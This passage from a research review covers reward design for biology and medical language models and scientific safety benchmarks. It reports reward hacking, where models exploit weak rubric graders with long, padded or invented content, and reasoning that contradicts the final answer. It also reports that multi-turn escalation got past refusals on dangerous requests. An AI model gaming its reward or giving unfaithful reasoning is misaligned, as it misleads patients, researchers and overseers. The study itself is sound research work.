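The comparison also leaves out the small network that supplied the rewards, so readers cannot tell whether rbio1 became better than this checker or only learned to reproduce its predictions in words.

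### Why the order of verifiers mattered

Combining experiments with the predictive model gave a higher F1 than using either alone, whatever the order. With a fifth of the data and no step-by-step prompt, F1 was 0.578 for experiments alone and 0.588 for predictions alone. F1 rose to 0.648 when the two were mixed at random, 0.641 with experiments first and 0.623 with predictions first. The differences between the three combinations are smaller than their margins of error. Because the two verifiers, experiments and the predictive model, scored separate sets of questions, part of the gain may come from training on more questions.

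Training on the Gene Ontology first and on experiments or predictions afterwards worked much better than the reverse. The Gene Ontology reward made the model find more true effects but also raise more false alarms. The knowledge base describes what genes do, not whether a particular knockdown changes a particular gene, and a model that has learned to recall facts about two genes can easily find a reason to connect them. Later training on experiments taught the model when to answer "no", and training on the Gene Ontology last undid some of this. Istrate and colleagues recommend starting with broad, noisy sources and finishing with the most accurate ones.

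### When the checker is wrong

Agreement with a predictor is useful only to the extent that the predictor's outputs match what happens in real cells. The announcement acknowledges that soft rewards can produce an inaccurate model, and says the team guarded against this by comparing rbio1 with other language models. rbio1 outperformed them, so the rewards were right often enough to help, but this comparison cannot reveal the mistakes that rbio1 learned from its checker.

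Predictors of this kind are still unreliable. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models in a public contest did not consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford, 2026) tests a very simple method that predicts the effect of a knockdown by averaging the measured effects of knocking down related genes. This method beat all but one of the more complex models in the comparison.

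For 60% of genes, this simple method was almost as accurate as the experiments' reproducibility allows. Most of its errors came from the remaining genes, whose knockdowns tended to have weak effects and which generally had fewer related genes in the data. If rbio1's checker fails in a similar way, its mistakes fall mostly on particular kinds of gene, and more training questions would not average them out.

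A checker can also score well with little information about the knockdown. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, point out that some genes respond to almost any disturbance. A predictor that always outputs "yes" for those genes gets a good overall score, whichever gene the laboratory suppressed. A fairer test takes one responding gene at a time and measures how well the predictor ranks the knockdowns that affect it above those that do not. On this measure, a simple vote among known results for the same gene raised the average across four cell lines from chance (0.5) to 0.703. The PerturbQA scores for rbio1 combine all genes, so they do not rule out the shortcut of always predicting "yes" for genes that respond to almost anything.

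Larger students copied only some of their supervisors' mistakes in the weak-to-strong experiments, but a more capable model may not avoid the predictor's mistakes here, because its pretraining cannot include the result of a knockdown that nobody has performed. A developer can test for copying by holding out experiments whose results contradict the predictor. If the model gives the predictor's wrong answer on these experiments more often after training than before, it has learned the predictor's errors.

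Harder tests of the predictors are under way. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), this year's contestants receive no training set and must predict knockdown responses in six cell lines without having trained their models on perturbation data from those lines.

### Reconstructing the question from the answer

*CellDuality*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains a model without an outside checker. The model first predicts how a cell will respond to a drug. It then works backwards from the original cell and its prediction to name the drug, and earns a reward if it names the right one. The method assumes that a realistic response contains enough information to identify the drug that caused it.

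When the answer is only a label, such as a cell type, the model has too little information to reconstruct the cell. The training program therefore hides some of the cell's most active genes, and the model has to fill them in using the label it chose.

Paper Notes' *CellDuality*, a summary of the work, gives results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For drug treatments outside the training data, the distance between predicted and real cells (lower is better) was 0.045 after SFT, 0.038 after training on reconstruction and 0.025 after reinforcement learning with the true answers. Reconstruction closed about 35% of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. It helped more with labelling cells from an unfamiliar data set, where F1 rose from 57.2 to 78.1, although a specialised model scored 88.7.

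The model could exploit this reward by learning to put a particular gene near the top of every response it predicts for a particular drug. It would then recover the drug perfectly, even if real cells never responded that way. Majority voting has the same weakness. The reported scores show that this did not ruin the training, but the run lasted only 200 steps, and the problem with majority voting appeared in longer runs.

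### Laboratory results as rewards

Using measurements as rewards removes the predictor's errors, but not errors in the measurements. In *PertMind*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on results from Tahoe-100M, a public atlas of about 100 million cells treated with drugs. The model reads the names of a cell line, a drug and a gene, along with background information, and receives a reward of 1 if it correctly answers "Up", "Down" or "No".

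The labels depend on how large and how statistically reliable the measured change is:

- "Up" or "Down" requires reliable evidence of at least a 1.5-fold change.
- "No" requires a change of less than about 15% and no sign of a reliable difference.
- Wu and colleagues discarded everything in between.

The strict rule makes the rewards more trustworthy, but the test also leaves out ambiguous cases, which are common in real experiments.

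PertMind could receive up to 0.15 in extra reward for predicting how related groups of genes respond, and 0.05 for correct formatting. These extras add up to less than 1, so a wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one. On five cell lines kept out of training, PertMind matched or slightly beat a system built on the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. SFT produced the first substantial gain, the reward for the gene's response alone added a modest one, and the full set of rewards worked best. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels for the related genes, performance fell below that of SFT alone, so even a minor reward can do harm if its checker is wrong.

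Fawkes and colleagues also used measurements as rewards, but they trained a language model to improve a predictor rather than to answer questions directly. The model edited the list of related genes whose effects the simple method averages, and they rewarded it when the new list predicted measured results better. The resulting predictor performed about as well as the best existing model. The language model's performance on PerturbQA also improved, although they had not trained it on that task.

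Both projects took their rewards from laboratory experiments that had already been completed. New experiments have mostly served other purposes, such as a final test of a model's predictions. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* describes C2S-Scale, a family of models of cells that its developers tuned with reinforcement learning. One of these models predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make cells more visible to the immune system when the signalling protein interferon was also present. Experiments on human cells that were not in the training data then confirmed the prediction.

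Models can also use new results without changes to their weights. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), language models chose which genes to test next and received the results of earlier rounds in their prompts. Every tested language model performed worse when those results were hidden, so the models had been using them. However, a system trained specifically to adapt to experimental feedback found the important genes more effectively.

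### Correct answers with contradictory reasoning

Measured answers do not guarantee sound reasoning either. In *OwkinZero*, Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) built eight data sets with more than 300,000 questions, mostly from patient data, drug experiments and biological databases. They used automatic checks to train Qwen3 models on seven of the sets and kept the eighth for testing. The questions in the eighth set were about which parts of a protein a drug could bind to.

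| Model | Average of all eight | Effects of drugs on genes | Binding sites (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.3% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| OwkinZero-8B | 76.8% | 99.2% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2% | 56.9% | 78.3% |
| OwkinZero-32B | 78.4% | 98.1% | 71.9% |

OwkinZero beat OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged 55.1%, though refusals on safety grounds counted as wrong answers and lowered the scores of commercial models. A score of 99% on drug targets and genes kept out of training is surprisingly high for biology, and the model may have found a pattern in how the questions were written. On the largest data set, which covers the characteristics of genes in different cancers, both OwkinZero models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

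Bigaud and colleagues tested whether the models' reasoning supported their answers by showing only the reasoning to another language model and asking which answer followed from it. Models trained on a single data set became more accurate on it, and their reasoning still matched their answers. The models trained on the mixture were more accurate overall, but their reasoning matched their answers less often. In one response, the reasoning led to B, "No", on the grounds that there was no direct evidence that blocking the gene CHEK1 would affect the gene AURKA, but the final answer was A.

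The rewards covered only the format and the final choice, so nothing discouraged this. A biologist who reads the explanation to decide whether to run an experiment could be badly misled, even when the answer is right. *DC-W2S* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes training a process verifier on imperfect labels instead of expert ones. Bigaud and colleagues treat part of their evidence on reasoning as anecdotal. Their judge tended to favour confident wording, and it may not understand questions it cannot answer.

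### Performance outside the training domain

OwkinZero's loss on binding sites raises the question of which stage of training helps a model with unfamiliar biology. New mathematics problems often follow familiar rules, but a new disease or species may involve different mechanisms. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models on DNA, RNA and protein tasks. They tested each model on familiar material and on molecular networks, a disease or a species that they had left out of training.

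SFT mostly helped with familiar material. On the DNA task, the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from about 68% after one pass through the data to about 90% after 16. On unfamiliar networks, its accuracy peaked at around 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% after 32. On the RNA task, accuracy on the unfamiliar disease fell by about 18 percentage points from its peak. Adding examples was safer than repeating them. On the protein task, training for a single pass on 20,000 examples instead of 4,000 doubled the smaller model's score on unfamiliar species, from 0.11 to 0.22.

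Reinforcement learning after SFT recovered some of the lost accuracy, adding about five points on unfamiliar DNA networks, with most of the gain in the first few passes. Continued pretraining on general biology texts made both SFT and reinforcement learning more effective, especially for the smaller model on unfamiliar DNA networks.

Fesser and colleagues then fixed the total at eight passes and varied the split between SFT and reinforcement learning. One to three passes of SFT followed by reinforcement learning generally worked best on unfamiliar material. On the DNA task, these schedules reached about 78%, while SFT alone reached 71% with one model and 68% with another. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixed schedules. A pass of reinforcement learning takes more computation than a pass of SFT, so the comparison favours schedules with more reinforcement learning.

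These experiments suggest that a model like rbio1 should learn the language of biology first, imitate worked answers briefly and spend most of its remaining training on reinforcement learning. However, Fesser and colleagues used small models and a limited set of tasks, and they scored only final answers. Because they rewarded success on tasks with known answers, their results do not show whether reinforcement learning would help as much with unfamiliar biology if a predictor supplied the rewards.

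## Baichuan-M2: written grading criteria in medicine

Baichuan-M2 is a medical reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that the Chinese company Baichuan released in 2025. It learned partly from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria against which a grader scores an open-ended answer. A laboratory can measure whether suppressing one gene changes another, but no measurement shows what a doctor should say to a worried parent. The aim was alignment in the broad sense of giving good advice, although some of the criteria concern safety, such as sending an emergency to hospital. (The section on SoSBench covers medical fine-tuning that makes a model harmful.)

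### Turning a checklist into a reward

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. One good answer might begin by asking the baby's age, and another might list the signs that call for a doctor, so a program can't compare them with a single reference answer. Doctors can still agree on much of what a good answer should contain or avoid. An invented rubric for this message might have three criteria:

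- +5 points if the answer says that a feverish baby under three months old needs a doctor urgently
- +3 points if it explains how to take the baby's temperature
- −4 points if it recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children

A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The usual scoring rule is then

score = points earned / sum of the positive points

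An answer that gives the warning about young babies but also recommends aspirin meets the first and third criteria. It earns 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 8, or 12.5%.

In training, an algorithm such as GRPO uses this score as its reward. Partial credit helps because it produces fewer groups in which every answer gets the same reward than an exact check does, which is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

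### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some of its 5,000 conversations were generated synthetically and others came from people trying to make models fail. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 grading criteria for the conversations. The median is 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test.

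The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own version of the test. Its documentation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who fears needles and low blood sugar. An answer earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her blood sugar and 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and loses 8 if it invents clinical details.

In OpenAI's version, GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This supports the grader's verdicts on individual criteria, but doesn't show whether meeting the criteria makes an answer good.

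The physicians' own scores give some reason for doubt. Physicians scored 13% when they wrote answers without AI and 48% when they could use answers from the best models of April 2025, which scored 49% on their own. It is hard to believe that the models' advice was nearly four times as good as the physicians'. Completeness is the largest category, with 39% of the criteria, so the short answer a busy doctor might write probably loses many points.

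Scores can also vary with the grader. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, in OpenAI's paper, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader. It scored 20.5% when Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini instead. Inspect Evals tested only 250 conversations, so the grader may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Simulated patients

A patient in a real consultation leaves things out, and the doctor has to ask. In *Baichuan-M2*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models that pass medical exams often do worse in clinical practice. They therefore built a simulator that plays the patient.

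Each simulated patient has a script with two parts. The medical part comes from real, anonymised patient records. The psychological part combines one of 16 personality types with a social background. For example, an introverted patient accepts information passively, and a patient short of money resists expensive treatment.

Small language models played these roles badly. They volunteered facts the doctor should have had to ask for, contradicted their scripts, or ended the conversation too early. Large models did better but cost too much to run throughout training. Dou and colleagues divided the work among three modules so that a small model could do it. One writes the patient's replies, another checks them against the script, and the third determines when the conversation is over.

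### A model that writes rubrics

Physicians could not write new criteria for every turn of every simulated conversation, so Baichuan trained a model, the rubric generator, to do it. Medical experts first defined what to assess, such as diagnosis, questioning, treatment, empathy and ethics. A language model proposed criteria for particular cases, and the experts chose the suitable ones and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Baichuan then used language models to expand this seed set and trained the rubric generator on the result.

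In a test on 100 cases, the generator's criteria matched the experts' 92.7% of the time, as judged by GPT-4.1, which also grades HealthBench. The test was lenient because two criteria counted as a match if they assessed the same dimension. The result shows that the generator covers the subjects experts care about, but not that it sets the right requirement for each.

### Training and results

Baichuan-M2 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general pretrained model, and went through five stages.

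| Stage | Material or reward |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Medical textbooks, guidelines and records, mixed with general and mathematical text |
| SFT | 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical, with reasoning written mostly by DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reinforcement learning 1 | Automatic checks on questions with one right answer |
| Reinforcement learning 2 | Generated rubrics for single open-ended questions |
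| Reinforcement learning 3 | Generated rubrics for conversations with simulated patients |

In the last stage, the generator received part of a conversation and wrote criteria for the model's next reply. The model therefore trained on parts of conversations, and no reward depended on whether a whole consultation ended in the right diagnosis.

The grader needed separate instructions for criteria with negative weights, which describe faults. For a fault such as "recommends aspirin", it tended to judge whether the answer was good instead of whether the answer recommended aspirin.

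Rubrics also led the model to "cover everything", as Dou and colleagues put it, which made its answers long. To encourage shorter answers, they added a bonus of 4/√length to the rubric score, which ranged from 0 to 1. An answer of 1,600 tokens would get a bonus of 0.1, and one of 400 tokens would get 0.2. The bonus applied only when a group's scores were already good, and it excluded the worst answers in the group, so the model could not raise its reward with answers that were merely short.

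On HealthBench Hard, Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7, behind GPT-5 at 46.2 but ahead of every other model in the comparison, including OpenAI's o3 and the much larger open model gpt-oss-120B. Unlike ether0, it also kept its general abilities, and it slightly beat Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, at following instructions.

Medical experts compared Baichuan-M2 with gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. Its clearest advantage was in communication, where they preferred it in 67% of evaluations. They preferred its diagnosis in only 43% and its safety in 34%, but this was still more often than they preferred gpt-oss-120B's, so many comparisons must have been ties. Baichuan attributes part of the model's advantage to closer adherence to Chinese guidelines.

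### Rubrics compared with other rewards

Baichuan-M2's results reflect the whole training process, so they don't isolate the effect of rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
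| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a rubric or a reference answer raised its score by about 8 points, and giving it both raised the score by 12. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as those written by physicians, as long as the model had a good answer to work from. In a separate experiment, rubrics written for each question worked better than one fixed list of general criteria for all questions.

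In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found this slightly better than adding up separate verdicts for each criterion, although separate verdicts are easier to inspect. They also found that removing the criteria that described faults made no difference to the result. They suggest that models write such criteria badly because it takes experience to foresee how an answer will go wrong.

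GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. The test criteria also resembled the training criteria. This is common. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests on the other 1,000.

Baichuan-M2 combines rubrics with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which using exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

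### Higher scores and worse answers

Two studies from 2026 separated real improvement from reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak or a strong grader, then had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the results. The weak grader, again GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, while the strong grader, gpt-oss-120B, agreed on 92%.

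The researchers counted how often the training grader gave new credit for a criterion that all three panel members considered unmet. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak grader typically erred by accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or by giving credit for something the answer only implied. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the original 7-billion-parameter model did.

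A better grader solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger grader to its untrained version on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the panel rated them lower for accuracy, relevance and especially conciseness. AI judges usually favour long answers (see the section on Constitutional AI), so this preference for the shorter ones is strong evidence that quality had fallen.

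Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward too much and penalise too little. In their data, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. They present this as a correlation and did not test it by changing the rubrics.

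*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised one HealthBench score and lowered another, and attributes this to adding up points. The model's score on the detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

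When the points for each criterion are added together, minor points can make up for a serious mistake. One of Gunjal and colleagues' training examples concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the safe first dose is about 150. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets all the other criteria gets 4.3 points out of 5.3, or 81%, under their additive scoring.

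*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested the rewards before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording could change it.

### Grouped criteria, new criteria and fact checks

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by sorting related criteria into two to five groups and giving a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. If the two positive criteria in the fever example formed one group, an answer would have to meet both to earn any of the 8 points.

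This raised the score on the physicians' agreed criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and also improved the detailed score. Simply shortening the answers by 42% barely changed the agreed-criteria score. Addition is therefore part of the problem, but 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so missing penalties may well explain some of the remaining gap. The untrained model also had an advantage on the agreed criteria because it gave cautious answers that left out much of what the detailed criteria required.

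*Baichuan-M3* (2026), Baichuan's report on its next model, makes a similar criticism of the company's own method. It says that rubric training had encouraged long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details because the rubrics depended only on the question and so became predictable. For M3, an AI agent looks for faults in high-scoring answers and drafts criteria against them, and human experts approve the drafts. A new criterion takes effect only if the model often violates it, and is dropped once the model stops doing so.

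M3's training also includes a fact checker, which splits each answer into separate claims and looks them up in medical sources. False or uncertain claims lower the reward, but the penalty is close to zero until an answer's rubric score exceeds about 75%. Baichuan wanted to avoid making the model too cautious while it was still learning, but as a result, invented facts barely lower the reward for a poor answer. To save time, the checker reuses earlier verdicts on similar claims, and Baichuan acknowledges that it can confuse claims that differ slightly in dosage.

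M3's training also uses simulated patients who mostly wait for questions, because talkative ones had made training unstable. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which compares medical training systems, lists M3's consultations as about 21 turns long on average, whereas M2 had trained on fragments. A single reward for a long consultation can lead a model to ask redundant questions to try to cover more of the checklist. M3's training therefore multiplies the reward for a step by about 0.1 if the model repeats itself.

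M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, almost ten points more than M2. Wizwand's *Medical Reasoning on HealthBench*, an automatically compiled table, lists overall scores of 60.1 for M2, 65.1 for M3 and 66.2 for a version of M3 trained without the fact checker. If those figures are right, training with the fact checker slightly lowered the overall score, which would make sense if some points had come from unsupported details. M3 is about seven times larger than M2, so better rubrics explain only part of its improvement.

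On ScanBench, Baichuan's own test of consultations, M2 scored 39.9 for recognising urgent risks, about the same as experienced physicians at 40.1, while M3 scored 75.8. ScanBench counts how many items on a long checklist the doctor covers, which is close to what M3's training rewarded. M3's lead over physicians may therefore reflect thoroughness more than judgement.

Using several graders makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of one. *ClinConsensus* pairs GPT-5.1 with a smaller model trained under physicians' supervision. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three leading models only for evaluation, because running it throughout training would be expensive, and they caution that the three may miss the same errors. They also found a cheaper warning sign. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then measure the probability it assigns to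 those answers without the rubric. This probability stopped rising at about the point where the panel's scores stopped improving.

### Scores in late 2026

*InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, left HealthBench out in November because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. It uses HealthBench Professional instead, which has 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations and adjusts scores for length. On that test, the ten highest-ranked models all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. Baichuan-M2 had shown a similar pattern in the Chinese hospital cases.

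Rubrics for scientific research still leave plenty of room for improvement. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes a test that OpenAI built in 2026 with 750 research tasks in biology and drug development. Scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
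|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

OpenAI built both the test and GPT-Rosalind, the life sciences model that scored highest on it. On 171 of the tasks (22.8%), no model passed. Files and links made tasks harder, and GPT-Rosalind's pass rate fell from 45.1% on text-only tasks to 28.1% on the others. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points but rarely passed, often because it missed a constraint or left a calculation unfinished. Newer general models have since appeared, so these results no longer show the limit of what AI can do.

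Even rubrics written by experts can reward breadth over judgement. One published LifeSciBench task involves choosing the one or two most promising therapies for a cancer patient, but its rubric gives points for naming five drug targets and has no penalties. An answer that discusses only the two targets in the rubric's final recommendation can earn at most 61 of the 76 points. That is enough to pass, but a model trained on such a rubric would learn to mention all five.

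### The remaining work for experts

Rubric training automates grading more fully than it automates setting standards. Baichuan's experts chose and weighted the first criteria, and for M3 they also approve new ones, but they did not have to read every answer. Gunjal and colleagues' models wrote rubrics as useful as the physicians' only when given reference answers, which have to come from an expert or a stronger model. Medical criteria have to fit the individual case, so they take far more expert time than Constitutional AI's short list of principles, which could cover every harmful request.

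None of these projects measured whether patients recovered faster or suffered less harm. Baichuan's experts judged written answers to 57 cases, and the benchmarks score answers against criteria. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on HealthBench Professional, warns that such scores cannot replace clinician-led trials or studies of real outcomes. Liu and colleagues say that LifeSciBench does not measure a model's effect on actual research.

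## SoSBench: safety of specialised scientific models

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models refuse dangerous scientific requests, which is alignment in the narrow sense of safety. The study gave 3,000 such requests to 26 general models and six domain-specialised ones. Most of the specialised training described so far rewarded correct or complete answers, and only ether0's last stage taught a scientific model to refuse.

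The requests cover chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology, with 500 in each field. Jiang and colleagues took hazardous terms from official lists, such as fire-safety ratings for chemicals, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and US drug schedules. They also looked up formulas, trade names and other synonyms, so a model often needs some knowledge of the field to recognise the danger. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn the terms into requests meant to look innocent to a lay reader. About 37% of the requests are for harmful writing, such as misinformation, 24% are for instructions, and almost none are for a bare fact.

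Jiang and colleagues tested the draft requests on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and removed those that drew no harmful answer from any of them. This removed requests too obscure to matter. But because every remaining request had already drawn a harmful answer from at least one of these weaker models, the scores don't measure the share of all dangerous questions that a model would answer.

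GPT-5 graded every response as harmful or not. The table shows the share of harmful responses from some of the general models.

| Model | All six subjects | Pharmacology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.5% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

Most models did worst on pharmacology. Jiang and colleagues suggest that earlier safety tests had covered it less than biology and chemistry. GPT-4.1 can score zero on AdvBench, an older test that needs little scientific knowledge, but its good behaviour on those familiar requests did not carry over to SoSBench.

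### The six specialised models

| Model | Field | Harmful responses in its own field | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | Chemistry | 45.4% | 59.3% |
| PsychoCounsel-Llama3-8B | Psychology | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama3.1-70B-ShiningValiant2 | Several sciences | n/a | 71.8% |
| Intern-S1 | Several sciences | n/a | 72.9% |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | Medicine | 68.6% | 75.2% |
| BioMistral-7B-SLERP | Biology | 90.2% | 91.5% |

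All six did worse than the median general model (about 47%), but five did better than general models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B. Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Further training on a field's texts may weaken the model's earlier safety training, much as ether0's training removed its ability to hold a conversation. Alternatively, developers may start from a base model with no safety training and add too little afterwards.

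The scores don't show which of these explanations is right, because Jiang and colleagues did not test each model before and after it was specialised. The closest comparison is with Zephyr, the general assistant that learned from GPT models' answers, which scored 90.3% in another part of the paper. Zephyr and BioMistral are both based on Mistral 7B and scored almost the same, so I suspect that BioMistral's result owes more to weak safety training in that family than to its training in biology. Specialisation seems more likely to have weakened safety in ShiningValiant2. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, and it scored 17 points worse than Llama 3.3 70B, a later general model of the same size.

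A second comparison has similar limits. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) tested four science models and three general ones on requests from HarmBench, a public safety test. The table gives the share of requests that led to harmful content.

| Model | Type | Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | General | 0% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 4% | 41% |
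| Llama 4 Scout | General | 14% | 53% |
| Darwin1.5-7B | Science | 14% | 6% |
| Galactica-120B | Science | 56% | 17% |
| FORGE-L | Science | 70% | 17% |
| SciGLM-6B | Science | 92% | 39% |

The order largely reverses for cybercrime. Herron and colleagues suggest that Darwin and Galactica may have known too little about cybercrime to help. Judging by the percentages, each category had fewer than 30 different requests, and the science models were mostly older or much smaller than the general ones, so specialisation is only one of several possible causes of the differences.

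SciTrust 2.0 also tested whether models could judge if research scenarios were ethical. The general models were right at least 96% of the time, while FORGE-L was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On scenarios about dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends, Darwin was right 58% of the time, but 90% after seeing two worked examples. Some of its earlier errors were probably due to trouble with the test's format rather than a lack of ethics.

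### Model size and longer reasoning

Larger models were often safer, but not always. The share of harmful responses fell from 58.1% for Llama 4 Scout to 34.8% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 94.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 87.8% at 70 billion. In the Gemma 3 family it hardly changed, and rose slightly at the largest size. Jiang and colleagues propose that scale increases both a model's knowledge and the effect of safety training, and that safety improves only if the effect of safety training keeps up with knowledge. This is consistent with the results, but the paper did not test it by varying the amount of safety training.

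A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced harmful responses from o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hide their reasoning, but increased them from Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which show it. The grader also read any visible reasoning, so a model could fail by working through dangerous details even if its final answer was a refusal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still responded harmfully far less often with reasoning switched on (14.1%) than off (42.7%). This suggests that some reasoning helps, but that longer reasoning gives a model more room to disclose dangerous details.

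Refusals were also easy to get around. When another model rephrased and escalated each request over up to five turns, all four models tested gave harmful responses more than 90% of the time. Without this rephrasing and escalation, two of them, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, had given harmful responses to 25% and 46% of the same requests.

### Reliability of the grader

GPT-5's verdicts matched human labels 85% of the time. The researchers labelled the responses themselves and left out any they were unsure about, so agreement across all responses is probably lower. LlamaGuard, a much cheaper safety classifier, matched the labels almost as often. An earlier version of the paper used GPT-4.1 as the grader and gave DeepSeek-R1 79.1% instead of 84.9%. GPT-4.1 is still the default grader in Inspect Evals' *SOS BENCH*. A gap of five or six points between two models may therefore be due to the grader, but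 the gap between Claude and DeepSeek-R1 is far too large for that.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. The grader's instructions treat any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct, so a useless recipe gets the same mark as a working one. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *SciHazard* that experts disagree when they have to rate harm with one number. They had three doctoral candidates rate answers to 173 dangerous requests, at about an hour and a half per answer. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.57 for a single harm score, but 0.81 for whether somebody could carry out the instructions and 0.77 for how much the answer added to public knowledge.

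SciHazard therefore scores each response as

harm = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. E and N, each from 1 to 4, measure how usable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. If a request has a severity of 4 and the answer gets 3 for usability and 1 for new risk, the harm is 4 × 1 × (3 + 1)/8 = 2. Li and colleagues also altered critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would fail. Their score fell by 27%, while the ratings from judges that gave a single overall rating hardly changed.

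### Newer models

In June 2026 the benchmark's website, *SOSBench*, still listed only the original 26 general models. SciHazard is more recent and has 2,400 harmful requests and 600 legitimate ones across 12 subjects. The legitimate requests reuse the alarming vocabulary of the harmful ones but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. SoSBench has no such requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

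| System | Type | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Average harm when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
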